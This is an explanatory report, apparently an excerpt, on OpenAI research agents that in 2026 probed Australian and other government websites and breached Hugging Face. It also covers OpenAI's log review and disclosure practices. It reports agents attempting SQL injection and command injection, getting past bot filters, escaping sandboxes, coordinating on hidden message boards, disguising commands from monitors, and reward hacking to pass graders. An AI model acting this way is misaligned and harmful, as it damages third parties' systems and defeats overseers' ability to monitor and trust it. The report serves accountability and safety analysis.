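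Some of the evidence of what agents sent to the institute's website comes from outside OpenAI and the government, unlike the evidence about Services Australia. Researchers at Transluce, an American nonprofit, found traces of the agents' requests in public records. They published their findings on 23 September, five days before OpenAI named the institute in its apology.

### What OpenAI says happened

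In the passage that Gibson reproduces, OpenAI wrote that its agents had retrieved aggregate statistics from sources including the institute's website, and had directly queried the data behind charts. It said this material "appears to have been publicly available". OpenAI also described "separate attempts to bypass access controls", which it said were unsuccessful, and added that the agents had not accessed individual medical records.

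The institute has little reason to object to the downloads. As with the crime map in New South Wales, an agent that requests data directly from a chart's server may get only what a visitor could have read on the screen. OpenAI may have had more reason to object, because its agents used "third-party browsing and download services", meaning that someone else's computer opened the pages and passed on the contents. The agents may have done this because the research environment did not let them reach the site themselves, or because the site was turning away automated visitors. In either case, the agents may not have been free to fetch the statistics this way, even if the statistics were public.

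OpenAI wrote much less about the failures, and didn't give dates, the number of attempts or the techniques used. Information Age reported that the agent was trying to get "non-public medical data", so it was not just looking for a faster way to download public tables.

### Transluce's search of public records

Transluce builds tools for monitoring and testing AI systems. Its founder and chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, is also an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, according to MATS's page on him. Transluce tells potential donors that developers have used its systems to align models such as Claude 4, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which is a reason to read its work on OpenAI with some care. But the researchers released their dataset, so anyone who suspects bias can check the requests.

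Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) based *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* on the records of a web security service. When a user submits a web address, urlquery.net opens the page and reports whether it looks dangerous. An agent with restricted internet access can use such a service to reach pages it cannot visit directly. The service also keeps public reports of many of its scans, and these were still available months after the agents had finished.

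The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, dating from November 2025 to September 2026. They are less sure about the earliest ones, which were bursts of requests for theme park statistics and Thai government data. The evidence is stronger from 6 March 2026, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement figures requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally sent its own program through urlquery.net. From mid-April, the same technique appears in thousands of requests. The latest similar activity dates from 16 September, about a month after OpenAI's review had identified the Australian cases.

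Most of these requests were attempts to look something up, but in three cases the agents tried to hack the website after ordinary methods had failed. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the institute, and Data USA, a free service that turns American government data into charts. Alexander Martin lists the techniques as SQL injection, path traversal and command injection, all long-established website attacks. Cable and colleagues called the extent of the activity "minor". They counted only a few probes at each site and saw no evidence that any had worked.

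A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported more targets in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, after adding records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had used in much the same way as urlquery.net. They found failed hacking attempts against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency. They also found agents probing many other American government websites, including those of the White House and the Department of Justice, with aggressive methods that fell short of hacking but sometimes broke the sites' explicit rules. None of the records showed an agent obtaining non-public information.

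| Website | Dates in 2026 | What it offers | Evidence that the agents were OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Digital collections | No direct link |
| Data USA | 28 May | Charts of US government data | Targets, tactics and timing match a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Historical records | Similar tactics only; the researchers do not confidently attribute it |
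| US Department of Education | 17 June | Civil rights data on schools | Thousands of requests carried a tag beginning "oai" |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Charts of health and welfare data | The same match as for Data USA, and OpenAI's own statement that its agents made attempts there |

Transluce's dates for the institute do not fit Information Age's timeline. Information Age reported that the agent gave up on the institute before entering the Medicare service early on 19 June, Canberra time. If Transluce's dates are in Universal Time, as they are in its chart of daily scans, the requests it recorded began more than a day later. Agents therefore probably targeted the institute on at least two occasions, and some were still trying after another had entered the Medicare service, though it is also possible that one of the accounts has the date wrong.

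### How strong the link to OpenAI is

No record on urlquery.net proves who operated an agent, so the attribution depends on an earlier discovery. On 4 September, four researchers reported in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they had found about 18,000 posts left by agents on a small German volunteer wiki during web research tasks. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions, and identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI later confirmed publicly that they were its own. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding more such gathering places soon after this discovery.

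Cable and colleagues then compared the wiki with the scans. Agents in both sought data from many of the same sources, including the institute and Data USA, and used similar tactics. The number of scans using the technique first seen in March collapsed on the same day as activity on the wiki.

The timing is the best of this evidence, because it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated operators had all stopped on one day in June. Shared tactics are weaker evidence, since other companies' agents also try to get around restrictions. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's post from 14 October reporting that models called MiniMax, GLM and Grok tried to bypass registration and bot checks during benchmark runs. Shared targets are also weaker evidence, because some of the questions come from public benchmarks that any developer can use, and rival companies' agents would then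 look for the same obscure table.

The Education Department case rests on different evidence. On 17 June agents made more than 200,000 requests to the department's website. Cable and colleagues matched many of them to a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried the "oai" tag, and 99.6 per cent of those fitted the question. The tag is not proof, because anyone can add it to a web address, but an impostor would have had little reason to do so in June, when nobody was known to be looking. Smalley and Greig also attribute the failed attempt on the department to OpenAI's agents.

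The evidence is weaker in the Canadian case. Arquivo.pt captured 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, apparently from agents researching divorces between 1905 and 1911, and 13 of the requests contained attacks. The researchers noted the resemblance to OpenAI's agents but drew no further conclusion, which seems right because the resemblance can establish little.

OpenAI did not dispute the first report. A spokesperson told Martin that much of the activity overlapped with "cases at varying stages of investigation" in its own review. OpenAI may not have found the rest, or may not have recognised it as its own, but the spokesperson did not say which. OpenAI had also contacted "the two affected American entities", presumably Data USA and the University of New Mexico. This is a little surprising, because Transluce had not tied the New Mexico attempt directly to OpenAI. The company may have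 found the attempt in its own records or written to the university as a precaution.

### Whether every attempt failed

OpenAI said the attempts at the institute were unsuccessful, but there is one piece of evidence against this. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* that Transluce's researchers determined that Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, blocked two of the attempts. They also determined that the agents then got past the bot filters on a pre-production server, which developers use to test changes before releasing them.

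Deutscher's article needs to be read carefully because it conflates the Medicare access with the attempts at the institute. Its detail about the second server is plausible, though, because Cable and colleagues describe the target as a group of the institute's chart servers.

A bot filter is an access control, so if Deutscher is right, at least one attempt to bypass an access control succeeded. OpenAI may have meant only that the agents never reached anything private, and Transluce's findings don't contradict that. An automated visitor that gets past a bot filter can see the same public pages as a human visitor, but has no right to anything else. However, a pre-production server may hold unfinished material that the institute had not decided to publish, and the institute would want to know that agents had accessed the server.

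Transluce's records are not enough to establish what the agents found, because they cover only public scans on one service. Cable and colleagues acknowledge that agents could have succeeded through private scans or some other route. The Medicare case was the most serious in Australia and happened within days of the attempts at the institute, but the Medicare service is not among the three hacking targets the researchers found. The scans also do not include the agents' instructions or reasoning, so the researchers inferred the tasks from the data requested. This inference is convincing when thousands of requests fit one benchmark question, but less so when there are only a handful.

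Even so, these records contain details missing from OpenAI's apology. The scans show recognised hacking techniques, while OpenAI wrote only of attempts to "bypass access controls", which might mean no more than retrying a blocked page. The scans also show agents doing similar things to websites in other countries, in some cases weeks before the Australian incidents. Investigators can compare the dates in these records, which OpenAI does not control, with the institute's server logs.

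### OpenAI's disclosure threshold

According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI at first considered the institute's case too minor to meet its disclosure criterion because it "seemed consistent with public access". That description fits the downloads but not the attempts to get past access controls, which people reading public tables do not normally make. OpenAI either judged the case by what its agents had obtained or did not yet know about the attempts when it decided.

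It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the criterion. Smalley and Greig report how the company applied it to the institute but do not quote it. An agency that has not heard from OpenAI therefore cannot tell whether the company found no activity on the agency's website or found some and considered it too minor to mention.

One can reasonably argue for counting only successful attempts. Automated programs constantly send suspicious requests to public websites, and ordinary defences reject most of them. If developers reported every one, agencies would have more notices to read and would be more likely to miss a serious one. Failed attempts also leave agencies little to repair. After Transluce told the US Education Department about the attempted hack on its website, a spokesperson said the department had observed no impact on its services.

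Whether an attempt succeeds depends largely on the website. By Information Age's account, the agent that failed at the institute was the same one that got into the Medicare service shortly afterwards. It had the same task and was just as ready to look for a way round, but the Medicare server was weaker. A threshold that counts only successes would leave out the agent's conduct at the institute. Adrian Culley, an engineer at the security company SafeBreach, told Deutscher that the notable thing was that "nobody built the agent to stop when it hit one", meaning an access control. The agent already had that fault when its attempts at the institute failed.

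A rule that requires developers to report only successful attempts also lets the developer decide what counts as a success, using records that only it can see. OpenAI has already had to revise its assurance to Services Australia about credentials. The institute could check a similar assurance against its own logs, but only if it knew about the attempts. Notice of the failed attempts would have given the institute a reason to examine its pre-production server, although it would not have prevented the Medicare access, because OpenAI discovered both the attempts and the access only in August.

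The better rule would cover any attempt, successful or not, in which the agent was evidently trying to get past a control, and exclude clumsy queries and heavy traffic. A developer is well placed to tell these apart because it has the agent's commands and often its reasoning, while the website's owner has only the requests. The developer could report actual access immediately and send each owner a periodic list of failed attempts, which would address most of the concern about overloading agencies.

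Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has already disclosed failures in its own testing. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper on a set of cyber security evaluations in late July. In 122 attempts at two test challenges, the institute found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. It described the agents' efforts as unsuccessful and knew of no real-world harm.

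## The sites disclosed later and OpenAI's review of past runs

OpenAI found another Australian case on 29 September, the day its written apology appeared in Australia. In June an agent had queried a fire history service belonging to the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, which was not among the four agencies listed in the apology. OpenAI was still searching its old records and said it expected to find more cases.

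### The fire history service

The parks service has a web application with historical information and data on fires. In a statement to the American network ABC News (not the Australian broadcaster that obtained the email to Services Australia), OpenAI said its model queried the service in a way that "went beyond its intended use" and gathered "summary fire statistics that weren't publicly available through the service" (*OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

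The quoted passages mention no password, command or file, although the headline calls this a hack, and the case sounds closer to the New South Wales crime map than to Medicare. An application like this often lets visitors look up fires one at a time, while its server can also return broader data, such as how much land burned in each district in a given year. An agent that writes its own requests could get those totals even if the public page had no button for them. This is a guess at what happened, because the statement doesn't go into that detail.

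The words "through the service" also don't make clear how private the statistics were. The same totals may have been in a published report, or easy to work out from the fires that visitors could see, in which case the agent took very little. Equally, the parks service may have chosen not to release them.

OpenAI said that "the results we reviewed" did not show the model retrieving personal information, which is narrower than saying it retrieved none. According to Xinhua's *Australian state reports second OpenAI website breach* (2026), the state Premier's Department similarly said investigations had not found any unauthorised access to personal information, but the state's environment department and cyber security agency were still assessing the impact.

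### Which site was the fifth

News reports counted the parks case differently. Xinhua correctly called it the second breach of a New South Wales government website, after the crime statistics bureau's. OpenAI had already named four Australian government agencies, so ABC News was wrong to call the parks service the second, and seems to have counted announcements instead of agencies.

The Guardian counted the parks service's website as the sixth Australian government site whose operator OpenAI had notified since September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report. But the four agencies in the apology and the parks service make only five, and Bot Mutiny does not identify the other one.

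The Guardian's count of six has at least two possible explanations. The apology mentioned statistics that agents had retrieved from "sources including" the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's website, so OpenAI left at least one source unnamed, and that source's owner may have received a notice. Or the Guardian may have counted two affected websites belonging to one of the four agencies. It is safest to describe the parks service as the fifth Australian agency that OpenAI publicly named and the sixth site on the Guardian's count.

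The parks case also cast doubt on a TechSpot article published the same day. *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that the confirmed unauthorised access was limited to the Medicare portal, and that the agents' dealings with other Australian government sites involved public information. But OpenAI said the fire statistics were not public on that service, and the server logs that the crime map returned were presumably not public either. Four days later, Kwon told the joint committee that OpenAI would promptly notify anyone affected by further cases.

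### How the review works

OpenAI began searching its past runs after its models breached Hugging Face in July. It had to do this because it had not monitored every run at the time. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its most advanced models and their reinforcement learning. The monitoring did not cover every training session or other use of a model with tools. It may not have covered the Australian research tasks, or it may have covered them and missed what the agents did.

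Kwon told the joint committee that the review goes back to November 2025, as Pearlman reported. The earliest scans in Transluce's dataset are from the same month, although Transluce is unsure whether agents made them. According to the documents tabled in Parliament, there were billions of runs, and OpenAI says the records total 50 petabytes, or about 50 million gigabytes. The company calculated that a person reading that much plain English at 240 words a minute, without sleeping, would need about 66 million years. The figure is correct if each word takes up six bytes.

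AI systems search the records first, and human investigators then examine the cases those systems pick out. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is looking for runs in which a model altered a website it had entered, or did something with a password or another credential. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that by early August it had used its coding agent Codex and other agents to scan more than seven billion logs.

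OpenAI says it is working back through the records "month by month", but it found the parks case seven weeks after the Medicare access, though both dated from June. According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, OpenAI says it discovered the Medicare access on 11 August, US time, 54 days after it happened. Either OpenAI had not finished reviewing June in August, or it went through June and missed the parks case the first time. Either way, a government cannot assume that OpenAI has found everything from a month in which it has found something.

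TechSpot reports that the work uses roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and costs more than US$500,000 a day. That is about $3 per chip per hour, so the figure could easily be computing costs alone. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) presents it as OpenAI's spending on the investigation, but Bot Mutiny ties it to the AI systems that sift the records. If Bot Mutiny is right, the figure excludes the investigators' pay.

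At this rate, a month costs at least $15 million. Fortune estimated that the computing OpenAI had used by early August cost between about $4 million and $15 million, depending on the type of chip. OpenAI planned to add computing power as it refined the process, so the daily cost would probably rise.

### Why the search takes months

If all 50 petabytes were text and OpenAI wanted to finish in 100 days, each of 7,000 chips would have to process about 800 kilobytes a second, more than the length of a typical novel. A large language model is unlikely to work that fast, so OpenAI presumably runs most of the records through a faster method, such as a keyword search or a small model, and keeps its best models for what remains.

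A fast filter makes mistakes, and with this many runs even a low error rate creates a lot of work. The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from OpenAI. Suppose a billion runs contain 1,000 real incidents. A first filter catches 99 per cent of the incidents and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. A second, slower filter checks everything the first one flagged, keeping 90 per cent of the real incidents and clearing 99 per cent of the false alarms.

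| Illustration | Real incidents remaining | Harmless runs remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| After the first filter | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
| After the second filter | 891 | about 10,000 |

After the first filter, there are about 1,000 false alarms for every real incident. If investigators spent ten minutes on each flagged run, they would need about 167,000 hours, a year's work for more than 90 people. The second filter cuts this to about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, and about one in 12 of the remaining flagged runs is a real incident. But together the two filters also discard 109 real incidents. OpenAI could lose fewer by making the filters less strict, but this would produce more false alarms.

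The second filter's assumed success rate is also optimistic, because when one AI model flags a harmless run as suspicious, another often will too. The real search covers billions of runs, so the totals could be several times larger.

A genuine case would take more than ten minutes to review, because an investigator has to work out what the agent obtained, whether the website's owner meant it to be public, and whom to tell. OpenAI spent 48 hours reviewing the parks case before it notified the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate. At that pace, one team would need more than 200 days to deal with 100 organisations, though OpenAI presumably has several teams.

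OpenAI cannot review every case at once, and a spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* said the company was prioritising cases by "the type of impact on a third party and its severity". This is sensible, since a stolen database password needs attention sooner than a table of old bushfires does. But investigators learn how severe a case is by examining it, so the order depends on how severe the case appears from the filter's results. A serious intrusion that looks like an ordinary download could wait for months. The rule may also explain why the parks case became known so late, if a filter had found it and ranked it as minor.

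OpenAI has said that the whole review will take months, and that some organisations will hear about events that are already months old.

### What OpenAI had found by early October

At about the start of October, OpenAI reported that it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world by 26 September. OpenAI says that a notice does not mean that an agent reached private information or compromised a system, and that it prefers to notify organisations when its models' activity exposes a possible vulnerability, even if the information may have been public. Some of the organisations may therefore have had no intrusion. The figure also counts organisations rather than visits, and agents may have visited one organisation many times.

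TechSpot lists the kinds of activity that OpenAI identified:

- bypassing access restrictions
- using exposed credentials
- injecting commands into websites
- turning public pages into message boards where agents exchanged information

The Australian cases include examples of the first three. The best-known example of the last is the German wiki where agents shared answers. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". OpenAI also disclosed that a model trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task publicly posted a researcher's token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

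The Hugging Face breach remained the most severe case OpenAI had identified, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, because a company that examines the most serious-looking cases first should tend to find the worst ones early, though it would be more so if OpenAI had been further along in its review. The company has promised to publish what it learns about its agents' behaviour and the weaknesses in its safeguards.

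### What the search can miss

A review of past runs can find incidents only in records that still exist. In September, Fortune (2026) asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10 per cent of the logs of its agents' activity in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had more reason to document that incident than any other, so logs from routine research tasks, which nobody considered important at the time, could have larger gaps.

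The search can also miss conduct it doesn't look for. Changed websites and credentials leave fairly distinctive traces, but heavy traffic does not, because each request may be harmless and the requests may come from thousands of separate runs. Bot Mutiny reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that traffic from agents it believed were OpenAI's may have contributed to a partial outage in May. A reviewer who read those runs one at a time might see only agents looking things up. The parks case is similarly hard to detect, since the model apparently changed nothing and the only problem was the kind of query it sent.

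The search is even harder when agents go through other companies' services. When an agent sends its own program through a site such as urlquery.net, its log shows a visit to urlquery.net, and the government website's name may be inside the program or encoded. A simple search for Australian government addresses could miss it.

If OpenAI's models tend to treat an exposed key as fair to use, a related model that reviews the logs may do the same and not flag the key's use. Human investigators would notice the problem, but they mostly see the cases that the AI systems pass on to them.

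Outsiders provide some check on OpenAI's review. Reuters reported further affected sites, according to ITPro, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal websites of Polish technology workers, where agents had left data for other agents in comments. OpenAI can test its filters on such cases, and a filter that misses one has probably missed others like it. Outsiders can rarely check the logs, though. Even in the Hugging Face case, Fortune reports, OpenAI gave the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood only six days at its offices and limited their investigation to the attack.

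According to the tabled documents, the review covers evaluation and training runs, so it leaves out customers' use of OpenAI's agents. Anthropic has the same gap. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the joint committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised dealings with Australian government systems. Orr could not say whether customers had used Anthropic's models on those systems, because of the company's "zero data retention" policy.

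## Why agents set ordinary research tasks went past access controls

An agent that was looking up spending on skin medicines ran commands on a government server. Its question was hard to answer, and training had probably taught it to keep trying, by any route, until it had an answer. It lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, it could reach the live internet, and no monitoring system alerted anyone while it worked. Most of this comes from OpenAI or documents tabled in Parliament. The point about training is an inference from other OpenAI models, mainly the ones that breached Hugging Face in July.

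| What contributed to the Medicare access | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A question whose answer was hard to find | OpenAI wrote that the model "had difficulty" | OpenAI has confirmed it |
| Training that rewarded finding an answer by any route | OpenAI found such rewards in the training of a model behind the Hugging Face breach | An inference for the Australian agents |
| An internal-only model without public safeguards | Information Age's timeline | Reported from the tabled documents |
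| Live internet access | OpenAI says it has since blocked such access in these research environments | OpenAI has confirmed it indirectly |
| Monitoring that alerted nobody | OpenAI found the access only by searching old records | OpenAI has confirmed it |

OpenAI has published excerpts of its agents' reasoning from the Hugging Face incident but, as far as is publicly known, none from the Australian runs, so those excerpts are the best place to look for a motive.

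### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and bring back a "flag", data that proves it got in. To measure what the models could do at their best, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access.

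The trouble had started two months earlier, during training on more routine tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not open from its sandbox. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to break out of the sandbox to reach the internet, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note asking others to upload it. It left the note on an internal service that agents used for installing software. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time.

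A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked out the service. After another alert the next day, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents had been using the service to communicate.

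The agents had a new message board a day later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and previously unknown security flaws to run commands on dozens of the company's servers. They also took credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity on its network.

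Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag, or answer, for any exercise. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They spent days trying to fool this check, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack more simply as an attempt to find or steal solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

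Most of the activity came from exercises that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

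Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope", but also noted that it served the goal. Another waited until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A few refused, including one that called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking". In a letter to Sam Altman, the American congressman Greg Casar (2026) pointed out that none of them had alerted a human.

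METR's researchers acknowledge limits to their findings. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the logs accurately recorded commands that did something other than what they appeared to do. Nobody has reported disguised commands in the Australian cases, but the possibility calls for caution in any review that relies on agents' own records.

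A more serious limit is that METR's remit did not cover the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI's explanation of how its models acquired these habits relies on its own analysis. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. It also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Those experiments would be the most informative test, because a bad habit that grows during training may have more than one cause.

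### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents shared answers on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, according to Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The agents used it for about two months, partly to exchange advice on hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

The wiki episode is closer to the Australian cases than the Hugging Face breach is, because the agents were doing web research rather than hacking exercises. Transluce found that some of them were looking for data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

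It is unclear when OpenAI knew about the wiki. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down in June. But Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), published in early September, reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode only weeks earlier. Perhaps both are right. An internal team had also seen warning signs in late May that did not reach the people who could have acted on them. If employees did stop the wiki agents in June, someone at OpenAI knew its web research agents were misbehaving at about the time one of them entered the Medicare service.

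### What training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach and found that the model had repeatedly earned rewards for going beyond the limits set for it. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and briefly considered whether this was allowed. It concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It then copied the library and received full credit.

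Another example from the technical report is more like the Australian tasks because it involved no hacking exercise or secret answer. An agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site had no button for setting the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and earned its reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

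Training can strengthen an agent's habit of trying to get around blocks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct figure and nothing for anything else. On questions with no easy public answer, an agent that searches only the published tables succeeds 5 per cent of the time, while one that also tries to get around blocks succeeds 15 per cent of the time. The second agent averages three times as many points, so training reinforces what it does. An agent that truthfully reports that nobody has published the figure gets no points, and neither does one that makes up a number.

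Now suppose the grader gives 0.3 points for correctly reporting that a figure is unavailable. An honest report then has a higher expected score than trying to get around a block, unless such attempts succeed more than 30 per cent of the time. But the grader has to be able to identify which figures are unavailable. If it gives credit for every claim that a figure is unavailable, agents will learn to give up on questions they could have answered.

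How much of this applies to the Australian agents can only be inferred. It may apply because OpenAI trained several research models in May and June, and because a missing file in an ordinary task prompted the spreadsheet agent of 8 May to try to break out. But OpenAI had deliberately trained the model behind the Hugging Face breach to be highly persistent, and nobody has established that the same model was involved in the Medicare case. Even for the Hugging Face model, OpenAI wrote only that the rewards "may have contributed" to its later conduct. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Casar complained, neither OpenAI nor METR has released the instructions and scoring incentives that the Hugging Face agents received.

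Pearlman's account implies that the Medicare run was an evaluation. If so, the agent received no reward for anything it did that morning, and any habit of getting around blocks must have come from earlier training.

### Experiments on models that break rules

Researchers had measured this behaviour before the Australian cases. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 runs, about 30 per cent, on a set of AI research tasks. In one case it tampered with the clock timing its program. On a larger and more varied set, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs. METR thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. The Hugging Face agents became similarly preoccupied with a scorer after reading about it.

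In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini deliberately made programming tasks impossible. They changed the automatic tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do, so a model could pass only by disregarding the description. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, passed 76 per cent of the time on one version of the benchmark. On another version, its pass rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent when the researchers gave it the option to stop and refer the problem to a human. This is the best experimental support for the idea that agents misbehave partly because they have no acceptable way to fail.

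Newer models behave similarly. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a second-hand summary of a report on models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes an agent that was supposed to design a problem-solving system but instead copied material from 17 code repositories and inflated its score tenfold.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym exercises. It compared the model's behavior under the brief instructions it gives research models with its behavior under the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The rate "can drop" more than a hundredfold with the product setup, though that wording may describe the best case, and the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. The result suggests that the tendency depends heavily on the developer's instructions and the software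 around the model.

All of these experiments used programming or hacking tasks, and none involved looking up a government statistic. Agents that tamper with tests on their developer's computer might be more careful with somebody else's server, although the Hugging Face breach is evidence that some are not.

### Safeguards, internet access and monitoring

Only some of the missing safeguards would have helped in the Australian cases, although the hundredfold result makes them look decisive. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would have let the Medicare question through, because asking what Victoria spends on skin medicines isn't dangerous. Instructions to stay within bounds would have helped, as would a system that checks each action before the agent takes it. OpenAI has such a system, called auto-review, in which a second model examines risky steps. When the company ran it on records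 from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

OpenAI said in its apology, quoted by Smalley and Greig, that it has since blocked live internet access in "these research environments" and now serves web pages from cached content. This implies that the agents had live access in June. If that access was part of their set-up, they did not have to break out of their environment to reach the internet, unlike the agents in the ExploitGym sandboxes.

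The technical report describes an earlier service called WebCache, which gave some research tasks controlled access to web content. A cache is safe only if it returns saved pages instead of forwarding requests to live sites. In May, agents used WebCache to create a repository on Hugging Face, so it must have forwarded some live requests. It is not public whether the Australian agents used WebCache.

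OpenAI says its current monitoring systems would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff for urgent review. Its monitors were not running on the relevant evaluations in the Hugging Face case, but it says that in a later test they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These claims are plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitor with hindsight, and a monitor will naturally do well on incidents its designers have already studied.

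Someone also has to act on an alert. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but staff let the run continue. Information Age reports that the Medicare case took place within about an hour, so a person who received an alert might have had very little time to intervene.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's competitors have had comparable failures, though the known cases came from cyber security tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

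Although a configuration mistake played a part, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, whereas METR did find one in the Hugging Face case.

Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Google's model entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), and Meta's entered one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

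These incidents suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but the Anthropic cases differ from the Australian ones in what the developer had asked for. Anthropic had asked its models to attack a target, and they attacked the wrong one. The same actions would have been a successful test if the network had been set up correctly. OpenAI had asked for a spending figure, and running commands on a Medicare server was an improper way to get it, however the network was configured.

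The Australian agents also had less excuse for not realizing they were on a real website. They were looking for real Australian statistics, so they had good reason to think the Australian government's website was real. They may have believed, correctly, that they were taking a test, but the server still belonged to somebody else.

### The model, the company or the websites

OpenAI mostly describes the Australian incidents as misalignment, which attributes them mainly to the model's behaviour. This explains why the agents tried to get past controls and why similar attempts were found on websites in several countries, but not why the attempts reached real servers or went unnoticed for weeks.

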